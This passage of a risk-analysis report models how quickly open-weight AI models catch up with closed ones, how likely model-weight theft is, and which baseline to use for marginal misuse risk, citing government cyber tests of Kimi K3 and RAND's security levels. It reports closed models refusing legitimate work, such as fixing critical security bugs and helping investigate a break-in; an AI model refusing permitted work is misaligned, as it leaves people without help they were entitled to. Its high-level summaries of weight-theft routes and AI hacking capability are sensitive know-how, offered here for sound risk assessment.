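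Attackers may also care about cost. A full run on a simulated network cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5, and AISI estimated that one with V4-Pro would cost $1.19 at the developer's prices. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. If runs fail partly by chance, a cheap model that is slightly less capable may be just as useful to an attacker, which would make the effective lag shorter than the one measured by comparing single runs.

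### Why the cyber figure does not carry over to biology

AISI states that its results don't support conclusions about other capabilities. One reason for caution is that models don't improve in every field at once. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models first matched experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024, but didn't complete an expert-level hacking task until 2025.

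Filtering the training data also looks more workable for biology than for hacking. The lag in biology could become much longer if developers of open models filtered thoroughly, but otherwise it might be as short as the lag in hacking.

The tests of gpt-oss give one rough data point. On SecureBio's biology tests, the maliciously trained version scored about the same as o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. The gap is seven and a half months if counted from OpenAI's first announcement of o3, which was in December 2024 according to Epoch AI's data. Other developers might also find it harder to match o3 than OpenAI did, since o3 is OpenAI's own closed model. Because there is so little evidence, an estimate for biological attacks should use a wide range for L, perhaps from three months to well over a year.

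### How close Kimi K3 came

Moonshot AI opened its next model, Kimi K3, to customers on 16 July 2026. It published the weights on 27 July, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). The company's own figures put K3 almost level with the best closed models. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists a score of 88.3% on a test of working through a computer's command line, compared with 88.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 88.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 trailed both on hard physics problems, scoring 23.4% against 28.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

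The two government institutes found a far larger gap in hacking. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which tests how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Those models reached the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses on the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 reached it for none.

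On The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it initial access, although their simulated network had no defenders who might have detected it.

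Safeguards may explain part of the contrast with Moonshot AI's figures. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' external safeguards, while Moonshot AI's tests left at least some in place. On one of Moonshot AI's coding benchmarks, Fable 5 handed 13 of 80 tasks to a less capable model and refused another. Such handoffs and refusals lower the closed model's score and make the open one look closer than it is. An estimate of L should compare models with their safeguards off, because L is about how long attackers must wait for the capability itself.

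A model described as "well behind the newest models" may trail them by only a few months. If several companies have just made a large advance, a model could be far less capable than theirs and still match the best model of five months earlier.

### Who can run a model of that size

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. AMD (2026), which makes AI chips, puts the files at about 1.56 terabytes, roughly seven times the minimum memory GLM-5.3 needs. vLLM is a program for running large models, and its *Kimi K3* lists at least eight top-end processors as the requirement. Northflank (2026), a cloud company, reports that Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more for serving many customers. Hardly any individuals or small groups own such equipment.

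Renting the hardware is much easier. Hyperstack, which rents out AI hardware, ran Kimi K3 on 32 older processors for $64 an hour, or about $10,750 a week. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case has less than $30,000, which would pay for up to 19 days of continuous use. The price would deter someone who was merely curious, but not a criminal organisation, and someone who had prepared their questions might need only a few days.

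A user can also rely on a hosting service for the hardware. NVIDIA offers Kimi K3 this way, under NVIDIA's own terms of use. Any protection then depends mostly on the host, as with the hosted version of GLM-5.3, because Kimi K3's own safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks in the government tests.

The lag therefore differs between groups of attackers. For those willing to rent machines or use a hosting service, it ended when Moonshot AI published the weights. Those who will only use their own computer, perhaps because they fear leaving a record with a cloud company, must wait until a much smaller model has the capability. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the leading models within a year.

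### Distillation

A developer that is behind can catch up faster through distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. Even perfect security around the stronger model's weights doesn't prevent this.

American officials, including the security agencies whose advisory was described earlier, believe that distillation helps Chinese developers. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models. Even if the accusation is correct, it doesn't establish how many months distillation saved the company. Moonshot AI would have made some progress without Claude's answers. It also changed the design of its model, which it says made training about two and a half times as efficient as for Kimi K2. Measuring the effect of distillation would require training the same model with and without the collected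 answers.

The Decoder also suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does so much worse at hacking than the leading models. This is plausible, because a developer can copy only the answers it gets. If a closed model's filters block requests for working attacks, the copy's training data will include ordinary programming but not those answers. The filters would then lengthen L for dangerous capabilities as well as lowering s. But a weakness in hacking does not prove distillation, since Moonshot AI may have put less effort into that skill.

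Companies can slow distillation by catching the accounts that do it, or by offering a new model only to a few vetted customers at first. Both give competitors fewer of the model's answers to train on. An analyst who assumes a company will restrict access this way should allow for a somewhat longer lag than past releases suggest.

### What defenders can do with the time

The lag matters to AISI because it gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to look for and fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers have a comparable model without safeguards. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls such periods "adaptation buffers". Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain why these buffers keep recurring. As computing becomes more efficient, a given capability gets cheaper and spreads to more people, but the largest developers benefit from the same efficiency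 and tend to reach the next capability first.

The obvious reply is that unused time only postpones the harm. Suppose defenders need W months to protect the systems that a new capability threatens, and start b months after it appears in a closed model. Attackers with uncontrolled weights then face unprepared targets for

b + W − L months,

or not at all if this is negative. If the work takes 12 months and starts at once, a lag of six months leaves six dangerous months, and a lag of nine leaves three. If defenders wait until the weights are public before they start, b equals L, and there are 12 dangerous months however long the lag was. Even then the delay has some value, because other defences may improve in the meantime, but it is worth much less.

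In cybersecurity, W should run until most people have installed the update that fixes a flaw, rather than ending when the fix is written. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases at about $1,000 each. The fixes were public, so they helped attackers find the flaws.

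People disagree about whether defenders can keep up. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue's argument works best for software that updates itself on millions of machines. Papadatos's objection works best for places that run old equipment with few technical staff, so an estimate for attacks on hospitals or power grids should use a longer W than one for attacks on web browsers.

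### Forecasting the next lag

All the lags so far are for capabilities that open models have already matched, which biases them towards short ones. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will soon repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on unusual machine-learning tasks, found that open models took more than a year to reproduce GPT-4's ability, but the first really capable open reasoning model came only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. The range for L should include both lags.

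Averaging over domains can make the lag look too short. Suppose a plan needs both laboratory advice, where open models catch up with closed ones after four months, and long unsupervised work, where they catch up after ten. An attacker who can't replace either has to wait ten months, which is three months longer than the average lag.

Counting from the release of a weaker model also understates the lag. On AISI's short tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro only matched Opus 4.5, so its release in April 2026 did not end the lag for the more capable Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 ended that lag in June. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not the best closed model at hacking at the time. V4-Pro's lag was therefore longer than seven months.

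Finally, forecasters shouldn't assume that companies will keep publishing their best weights. Alibaba and Meta have released many open-weight models, but Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Meta's Muse Spark as available only through an API. Suppose there is an 80% chance that someone publishes a matching model after six months and a 20% chance that nobody does within five years. The expected time under control is at least 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.4 years, nearly three times the most likely value of six months.

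That 20% may be too high, because the lag ends as soon as one company releases the weights of a comparable model. If five developers could each match a closed model and each had an even chance of keeping the weights private, the chance that all five would do so is about 3%. It would be higher if they shared a reason to withhold their weights, such as a new law or a serious attack.

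## Estimating the chance and effect of weight theft

Companies that keep their weights private can still have them stolen. The estimate accounts for this with the yearly theft rate h, which depends on how often thieves succeed and what they do with the weights afterwards. These two factors are easier to estimate separately.

### Five levels of attacker and defence

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, offers a framework for estimating the chance of theft. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. These fall into nine categories: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing the main security system, using attacks specific to AI, gaining access to protected data or networks, gaining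 physical access, attacking through suppliers, and using human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion.

RAND sorts attackers into five tiers by skill and resources. For each tier, it defines a security level that describes the defences a company would need to stop those attackers.

| Security level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Who they might be |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers |
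| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual hackers, or capable groups with other priorities |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Well-known hacker groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading cyber institutions in their standard operations | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A handful of operations by the most capable states |

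Strong defences against one category of attack don't make up for weak ones against another. A company with excellent network security can still lose its weights through a forgotten second copy or a bribed employee. The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a major risk, yet SL2 doesn't cover them. For a company at SL2, h therefore needs to allow for theft through employees, even if the company's defences stop most outsiders.

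RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The experts disagreed most about this level. Some thought that SL3 measures would be enough against all attackers, while others thought that no system would seriously hinder the most capable states, so an estimate of h for states should have a much wider range than one for criminals.

Large weight files are easier to defend because they take longer to copy out. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, so copying them out would take 18 days if hardware limited all outgoing data to one megabyte a second. RAND includes such hardware limits in SL4, although its experts disagreed about whether they work and whether legitimate users could tolerate them.

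### From one operation to a yearly rate

RAND's experts also scored how feasible each route is for each level of attacker, from 1 to 5. These scores can't be converted directly into h because they describe a single operation against an average technology company with SL1 defences, and an operation counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remain.

To get a yearly figure, one needs the number of operations in a year, n, and the chance p that one of them ends with the weights in the attacker's hands. If the operations succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one theft in the year is

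1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each operation has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds in a year is 4.9% with ten operations and 39% with a hundred. RAND's description of SL4 attackers includes states able to run more than a hundred standard operations a year, but those are spread over all their targets, and an analyst has to guess how many are aimed at AI companies. The formula also overstates the chance if the operations all fail for the same reason, because repeating them then adds little to the chance of success.

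RAND counts distillation as one of its 38 routes, but an analyst should leave it out of h because distillation already shortens the release lag L.

### What outsiders know about the defences

Outside analysts rarely know which security level a developer has reached. In autumn 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who represents Silicon Valley, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on attempts to access their weights and for details of their defences. Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (Reuters, in French) that the companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

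In The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, an OpenAI spokesperson says the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states. These correspond to the attackers in RAND's top three levels. But the spokesperson doesn't say how often that protection would fail, and h depends on this.

The same article gives reasons for doubt. Five people familiar with the matter said some OpenAI employees had warned for years that controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily learn sensitive details of its technology. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. OpenAI says its recent actions show that its security programme is working, and one person said it had moved a quarter of its production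 engineers to security infrastructure in August.

All of this is weak evidence about the weights. The charge against the engineer concerns a recording device, and he has not been convicted. The employees' complaints were mostly about technical know-how, which anyone with access to the company's code could see. A company can guard its weights well even if it is careless with its research notes. Still, the article is a reason for anyone estimating h to take the insider risk at OpenAI more seriously.

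When a company's security level is unknown, an analyst can average over the possible levels. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the company is at SL3, where criminals would have a 1% chance of stealing the weights in a year, and a 40% chance that it is at SL2, where they would have a 6% chance. The weighted average is 3% a year. These numbers are invented, but writing them down shows which ones an independent security review would change.

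### Leaks, stolen secrets and hijacked accounts

News reports often describe quite different incidents as AI theft, and few of them belong in h.

Model weights have leaked before. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites reports about Meta's language model LLaMA in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both companies also publish weights deliberately, so these leaks are poor evidence of how likely a leak is at companies that let almost nobody hold a copy.

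A thief who steals trade secrets gains knowledge of how to build a model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's framework to this knowledge and found 44 ways to obtain it. It is harder to protect than weights because it exists in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. It can also be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a developer whose methods were a year behind could steal the newer ones and train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing.

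Someone who stole only the secrets of how a model is made would still have to train it, which requires data and a great deal of computing. Stolen secrets therefore mostly help states and companies, and they belong in L because they let a rival catch up sooner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them.

In other cases, criminals hijack a business's access to language models and resell it, as Greig (2026) describes in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Investigators at the security firm Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and some victims' losses reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. These cases count under the leak-through share s because someone could cut off the access.

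The October 2026 breaches at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, come closer to weight theft. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), the company said that an intrusion had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, and that evidence linked it to a criminal group. Инк, a Russian business publication, lists model weights among the data that Fireworks said was compromised.

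Fireworks is a hosting company and doesn't develop leading models. Инк describes its business as giving developers access to open models, so many of the stolen weights may have been customers' versions of models that anyone could already download. If so, the theft added little to the risk of catastrophic misuse. Инк also reports that an intruder then attacked one customer, the coding company Cursor. The intruder used exposed credentials to publish a malicious software extension, a purpose for which passwords were more useful than any model.

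The breach still matters for estimating h because one of the two intrusions began at an outside cloud provider. A leading developer that lets a partner host its model also depends on the security of that partner and its suppliers.

There is no publicly confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights from its developer. The *International AI Safety Report* stated that no cases were known up to December 2025. Alper wrote in autumn 2026 that few cases of stolen weights were known, but did not name any.

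### How little a clean record proves

Even if every theft became public, the absence of confirmed cases would be consistent with a wide range of values for h. If each of five leading developers had a 5% chance of having its weights stolen in any year, the chance of no thefts in three years would be 0.95¹⁵, or 46%. That chance would fall below 5% only if the annual rate were above roughly 18%.

Many thefts would stay secret. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it spoke to said that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of never became public. If only one theft in four comes to light, the same clean record is compatible with rates of up to about 72% a year. We can therefore learn almost nothing about secret theft by states from the public record, though this is no reason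 to think the actual rate is anywhere near 72%.

The bias is much smaller for thefts that end in publication, because many people would notice if a leading model's weights appeared online. Undetected theft therefore makes h too low mainly for states, and to some extent for criminals who sell weights quietly. It hardly affects h for people who could only use published weights. An analyst who corrects for secrecy by multiplying h by the same factor for every group will badly overstate the risk from novices.

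A recent theft might also be missing from the record because nobody has found it yet, so the number of known thefts from 2026 will probably be higher in 2029 than in 2026.

### What 5% a year amounts to

Suppose an analyst assumes a 5% chance of theft each year, a rate invented here for easy arithmetic. The chance that the company keeps control of its weights for three years is 0.95³, or about 86%, so the chance of a theft within those three years is about 14%. Treating 5% as a continuous rate, as in the formula for time under control, gives 1 − e^(−0.15), which is also about 14%.

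The chance of theft from one company understates the overall risk, because attackers who want a capability can take it from any company that has it. If four companies had comparable models and each faced an independent 5% risk per year, the chance that at least one lost its weights within three years would be 46%. The companies' risks are probably linked, since they use some of the same suppliers and software, so the true figure would be somewhat lower. The overall risk still depends most on the developer with the worst security.

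The 14% is also only the chance that somebody has the weights, so h has to be estimated separately for each group of attackers. Suppose that 80% of thefts are by states that keep the weights to themselves, 15% are by criminals who sell access, and 5% end in publication. For a lone attacker who could use only published weights, h would be 0.25% a year, and the chance of getting access within three years would be about 0.7%. For a group that could also buy access from criminals, h would be 1% a year and the three-year chance about 3%. Using 14% for either would greatly overstate its chance of access.

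### What different thieves do with the weights

| After the theft | Who gains unrestricted use | Who still has to go through the company |
|---|---|---|
| A state keeps the weights secret | That state's own military, spies and laboratories | Everyone else |
| A criminal group sells access | The group and the customers it accepts | People who can't find or pay the seller |
| Someone publishes the weights | Anyone who can run the model or find a host | Only people who can do neither |

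A state that keeps the weights can use the model without a foreign company watching. How much this adds depends on what the state could already do with the model. Anterola and colleagues, in the guesses described earlier, put the leak-through share at 0.5 for ordinary public access, so theft would at most double what a state gets from a publicly available model. For a model open only to vetted customers, they put the share for states at 0.045, so theft would multiply the gain by about 22. A thief gains more by stealing a more tightly restricted model, so restricted models need the best protection.

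A terrorist group gains nothing from weights stolen by a state as long as the state keeps them secret, but states lose secrets too. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. A second theft could give the weights to people the state never meant to help, and the original developer could not prevent it. An estimate covering many years should therefore assume that some of the weights states steal later reach other groups.

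A criminal group would more likely want money. Greig reports that the trade in hijacked accounts already has people who specialise in breaking in and others who resell the access. A group with stolen weights could sell through the same markets, and it would have a reason not to publish the weights, since free copies would undercut its sales. It might also turn away customers who talk about killing people, because a mass killing would bring far more police attention than fraud. That is only a guess about criminals' self-interest, and it should count for little as a safeguard in an estimate.

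The group would need powerful hardware but would not have to own it. LB.ua reports that criminal and state-linked groups, including a Chinese espionage group, have broken into companies' cloud servers and run their own AI models there at the victims' expense. This would work better for smaller models, because the largest need far more computing power than most victims could lose without noticing.

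People who buy access to a stolen model can send requests, but they can't alter the model unless the seller lets them, and they lose access if the police shut the seller down. For them, this is closer to using a lax hosting company than to having the weights. The theft leads to something like open release only if the thief sells copies of the files, because any buyer could then resell or publish them.

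Publishing the stolen weights is the only branch that resembles open release, since it gives every group of attackers access at about the same time and can't be undone. However, defenders would benefit less than they do from an open release. Few hospitals, researchers or security companies would build their work on stolen files, and reputable hosts would probably delete them, while attackers would use them regardless. A published theft would therefore bring most of the risks of an open release with few of the benefits, and an analyst shouldn't assume the same benefits to defenders when estimating its net effect.

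A thief might also threaten to publish the weights unless the developer pays a ransom. Even if the developer paid, it could not check that the thief had deleted every copy.

### Whether theft defeats every other safeguard

In his letters, Khanna warned that the theft of one advanced model by a hostile group could endanger all of humanity. RAND argues more cautiously that anyone who has the weights faces a low barrier to misusing the model without restrictions. A thief needs computing power to run the model and a description of its structure, which they may be able to work out from the weights.

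A company's safeguards do little to restrain somewho steals the weights, because they either stop working at once or are easy to remove. Closed models may even be the most dangerous ones to have stolen, because a company that expects to keep control has less reason to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

The company's safeguards still work on everyone who doesn't have the stolen weights. If a state steals a model and keeps it secret, novices who want to make a virus still have to get past the filter, so the effort that went into it isn't wasted. Defences outside the model, such as screening DNA orders and patching software, also still work after any theft. Khanna's warning applies only to a theft by a group that wants to cause mass death and has the skill to use the model, or to a theft that ends in publication.

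A secret theft can also weaken the outside defences by misleading the people who run them. In the earlier example, defenders need 12 months to prepare and expect open-weight models to catch up after six. If a thief takes the weights after two months and nobody notices, the defenders' targets are exposed to that thief for ten months instead of six. When the theft happens, the defenders still think they have four months before anyone can attack.

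### Whether theft matters when open models follow quickly

The opposite claim is that theft hardly matters because a comparable open-weight model will be free to download within months. If that lag is six months and the theft rate is 5% a year, the chance that a model is stolen before a comparable one is released is about 2.5%. On average, theft would shorten the period of control by about two days. For six such models in a row, the average loss would total about two weeks over three years.

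The result changes if the lag is long. If nobody released a comparable model for three years, the chance of an earlier theft would be 14%, and theft would shorten the period of control by about two and a half months on average. When theft is unlikely, the time lost grows roughly with the square of the lag, because a longer lag gives thieves more time to steal the weights and, on average, more time to use them before a comparable model is released.

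States may have less need to steal weights if their companies can copy capabilities in other ways. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. But such models aren't complete substitutes. Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models in the government hacking tests, so someone who stole one of those in July 2026 would have gained substantial capabilities that no downloadable model had.

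The claim is also weaker for biology if developers of open models filter their training data, since the lag could then be much longer. It is weaker again for a model the company has not yet offered to anyone, because competitors can't learn from its answers and a thief inside the company could take it before outsiders knew it existed.

A 5% rate of theft adds almost nothing to the misuse risk from an attacker who can wait six months for open models to do what they want. Theft adds much more when the stolen model is far ahead of any public model and the thief can use it immediately. States are the thieves most likely to be able to do so, and their successful thefts are the least likely to appear in the public record.

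## Choosing what to compare a release with

A stolen or deliberately released model adds little danger when attackers can already download an equally good one. The marginal risk of a release is the risk with it minus the risk without it. Nobody can observe both, so an analyst has to compare the release with an imagined alternative, called the baseline. Two analysts who agree about everything a model can do may still disagree about whether releasing it is dangerous, because they assume different baselines.

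### One release, four baselines

Suppose that after a model's release, attackers make 1.5 serious attempts a year, each with a 4% chance of success. That gives 0.06 expected catastrophes a year. The table shows this figure minus each of four invented baselines.

| Baseline | Catastrophes a year without the release | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers have web search but no AI model | 1.5 × 1% = 0.015 | 0.045 |
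| Attackers have the best existing open-weight model | 1.5 × 3% = 0.045 | 0.015 |
| Attackers have closed models, as far as they can get past the safeguards | 1.5 × 3.6% = 0.054 | 0.006 |
| No AI model anywhere has the capability | 1 × 1% = 0.01 | 0.05 |

The highest result is about eight times the lowest. Web search is the usual baseline in controlled trials, including the laboratory trial described earlier. It works well for testing whether AI helps at all, but it counts help that attackers could already get from older models as part of the new model's effect.

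The last row also leaves out the people who make an attempt only because AI has improved their chances. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* starts its cyberattack models from a baseline of this kind, with no significant use of AI, and then estimates the risk again with every attacker using AI fully. The difference is the risk that AI as a whole has added. A government could use that figure to decide how much to spend on defences, but most of it isn't due to the latest release.

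For a decision about one release, the right comparison is with the best alternative attackers would have. In the example, this is a closed model with imperfect safeguards, so the release adds 0.006 a year, and only until someone else releases an equally capable model. This figure is low because of the leak-through share. If the safeguards held attackers to a 2% chance, their best alternative would be the existing open-weight model, and the release would add 0.015. Comparing a release with a closed model that never refuses, like the version of o3 in OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss, means assuming that safeguards stop nobody. If they do stop some attackers, that comparison makes the release look safer than it is.

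### A framework in six steps

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed six steps for assessing marginal risk, based on methods from computer security. They applied the steps to two threats: the use of AI to find security flaws in software, and sexual images of real people made or altered without their consent.

| Step | What to establish | Their 2024 answer for finding software flaws |
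|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would attack, how, and with what resources | Individual hackers, small groups or states |
| 2. Existing risk | How much danger there is without open models | Attackers already have automated tools for this |
| 3. Existing defences | What protects people now | Layers of security, and rewards for reporting flaws |
| 4. Marginal risk | What evidence there is that open models add danger | No known case of malicious users succeeding with them |
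| 5. Ease of defence | How defenders could respond to the added danger | They can use the same kind of model to find flaws first |
| 6. Uncertainty | What the conclusion depends on | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and use them |

They concluded that the marginal risk was low for software flaws. They judged it considerable for the sexual images, because people could adapt open image models to depict a specific person and good defences seemed hard to find.

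Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left steps incomplete. They call those six insufficient to show that open models increase the risk, though they don't call them wrong. Such studies are also insufficient to show that open models don't increase the risk.

The steps have held up better than the 2024 answers. By October 2026, Epoch AI had found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks, so the fourth answer would need new evidence. The sixth answer is also in doubt, since closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in in July 2026.

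### The American government's version

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an American government agency, based its advice to the president on marginal risk. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater than both the risk from comparable closed models and the risk from other technology, such as search engines and smaller AI models. The risk must also be one that future releases would add to what already published weights allow. This test comes close to comparing a release with the attacker's best alternative.

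NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to monitor the risks, including how far open models lag behind closed ones, and to be ready to limit access.

It wrote that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with biological or other weapons of mass destruction than the internet did. In a study by Zhang and colleagues two years later, novices with AI answered biology questions more than three times as accurately as novices with only the internet. The models had changed far more than the baseline had, so a finding of no marginal risk should include its date.

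NTIA admitted that most research covers models that are already public, so evidence for restricting a model might arrive only after its release, which is too late for open weights. NTIA also warned that distributing an unsafe open model isn't wise just because equally unsafe systems exist.

### Ten small increases

Analysts who compare each release with the models already available can miss a large rise in total risk. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 10%, the final risk is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the original. Each developer could still truthfully report an increase of 10%. The tenth increase equals about 24% of the original risk, because the first nine releases have raised the baseline.

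If each release is compared only with the one before it, risk can rise gradually without anyone noticing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this to the frog that doesn't notice the water heating up. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but calls it bad policy to make open-weight releases depend on a comparison with the previous open-weight release. It is often hard to tell which comparison a company has made. According to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, developers' safety policies are inconsistent about whether the baseline includes modern AI.

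Releasing ten models with the same capability adds little more risk than releasing one, because an attacker needs only one of them. The risk keeps growing if each model is more capable than the last, or if it runs on cheaper hardware and so reaches new attackers. Better defences can offset some of this growth.

An analyst can report both how much risk each release adds over the best alternative and how far total risk has risen above a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023. Tracking the total matters because a release that adds little could still push it over a limit.

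Both figures should be absolute. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that the same percentage increase means far more deaths when applied to heart attacks than to shark attacks. If the ten releases started from 0.01 catastrophes a year, the total is now 0.026. One more increase of 10% would add 0.0026 catastrophes a year, or 6,500 expected deaths a year if each catastrophe killed 2.5 million people.

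Tse and colleagues' framework has a similar weakness. They call for the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed models, and lighter measures for those well below them. As closed models improve, an open-weight model with a given capability moves into the lighter category without becoming any less dangerous. They recognise that small increases can compound, and want developers to review periodically whether the release threshold should change.

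### Relaxing safeguards because a rival has

Some companies' safety policies let them lower their safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI. For example, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify deploying a model by how little risk the model adds relative to competitors' models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked the company down for this. It also gave every developer less than 25% for defining tolerable risk in terms that outsiders can verify, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had used such a clause fairly. Companies revise these policies often, and a clause in one version may be missing from the next.

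The case for such clauses is that attackers can switch models. If they can get the same help from a lax competitor, strict safeguards stop few of them and still hinder legitimate users. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, made a similar argument in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle, and said that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on.

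This is a good argument for letting models fix bugs. It is a much weaker argument for letting them build attacks, because Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at that task in government tests. Dropping the limits on those models would give attackers help that Kimi K3 can't provide. A company that uses a rival's model as an excuse for dropping limits should first show that the rival's model is as good at the dangerous task.

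Even when the models are equally good, the developers' marginal risks can add up to only a small part of the total risk. In a discussion of *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant suggested that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total, but it can be far smaller. Suppose three developers each have an independent 90% chance of releasing the same dangerous capability. The chance that at least one releases it is 99.9%, or 99% if one of them holds back. Each developer can therefore say that its own decision changes the chance by less than one percentage point, even though the chance would be zero if all three held back.

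*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that comparing a release with models that competitors are expected to release could make every company reckless, partly because each expects the others to be. A clause that applies only after a rival's release avoids some of this problem. But it still lets the most careless developer set the standard, and *Beyond the Binary* notes that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

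A rival might also repair its safeguards or withdraw its model. A company that relaxed the safeguards on a closed model could then tighten them again, but one that published its weights could not. This makes such clauses much harder to defend for open-weight releases.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an industry letter, published by Microsoft, against prohibiting open weights. Its current version has more than 200 signatories, including OpenAI and Google, which sell access to closed models, and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD, which profit when more organisations run their own models.

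Much of the letter is about competition and control. It says open weights let businesses, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own, and that the resulting competition lowers the price of models, chips and cloud services. Customers can keep their data, adapt a model to their needs and avoid depending on one supplier.

The letter concedes that developers can't control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. It responds that defenders need comparable models and that more people can find and fix flaws in a public model. It adds that closed models can also be breached or misused, or can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

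The letter is right that nobody should assume closed models are safe. Its proposal to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms" works for fraud, where society can learn from many small losses, but the first demonstrated harm from an engineered epidemic could be millions of deaths.

Dario Amodei replied a few days later in the Anthropic statement described earlier. He said the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the letter about wider access and customer control, and about competition for at least some uses. He didn't think banning American businesses from using Chinese models would prevent attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

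He disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where he feared that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials. He argued that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines. Mistakes would also be permanent, since developers can't withdraw weights once they are released.

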